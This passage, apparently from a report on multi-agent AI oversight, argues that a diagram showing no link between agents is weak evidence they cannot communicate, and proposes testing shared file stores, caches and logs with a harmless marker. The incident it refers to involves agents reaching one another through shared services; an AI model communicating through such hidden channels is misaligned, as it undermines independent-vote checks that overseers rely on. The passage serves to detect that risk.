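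The incident shows that a diagram with no line between two agents is weak evidence that they cannot communicate. It can't be used to estimate how often voters influence one another, because the agents were not voting. A team that relies on independent votes can place a harmless marker in one agent's workspace and check whether the others can read it. The team should repeat the test for every service the agents share, including file stores, caches and logs.
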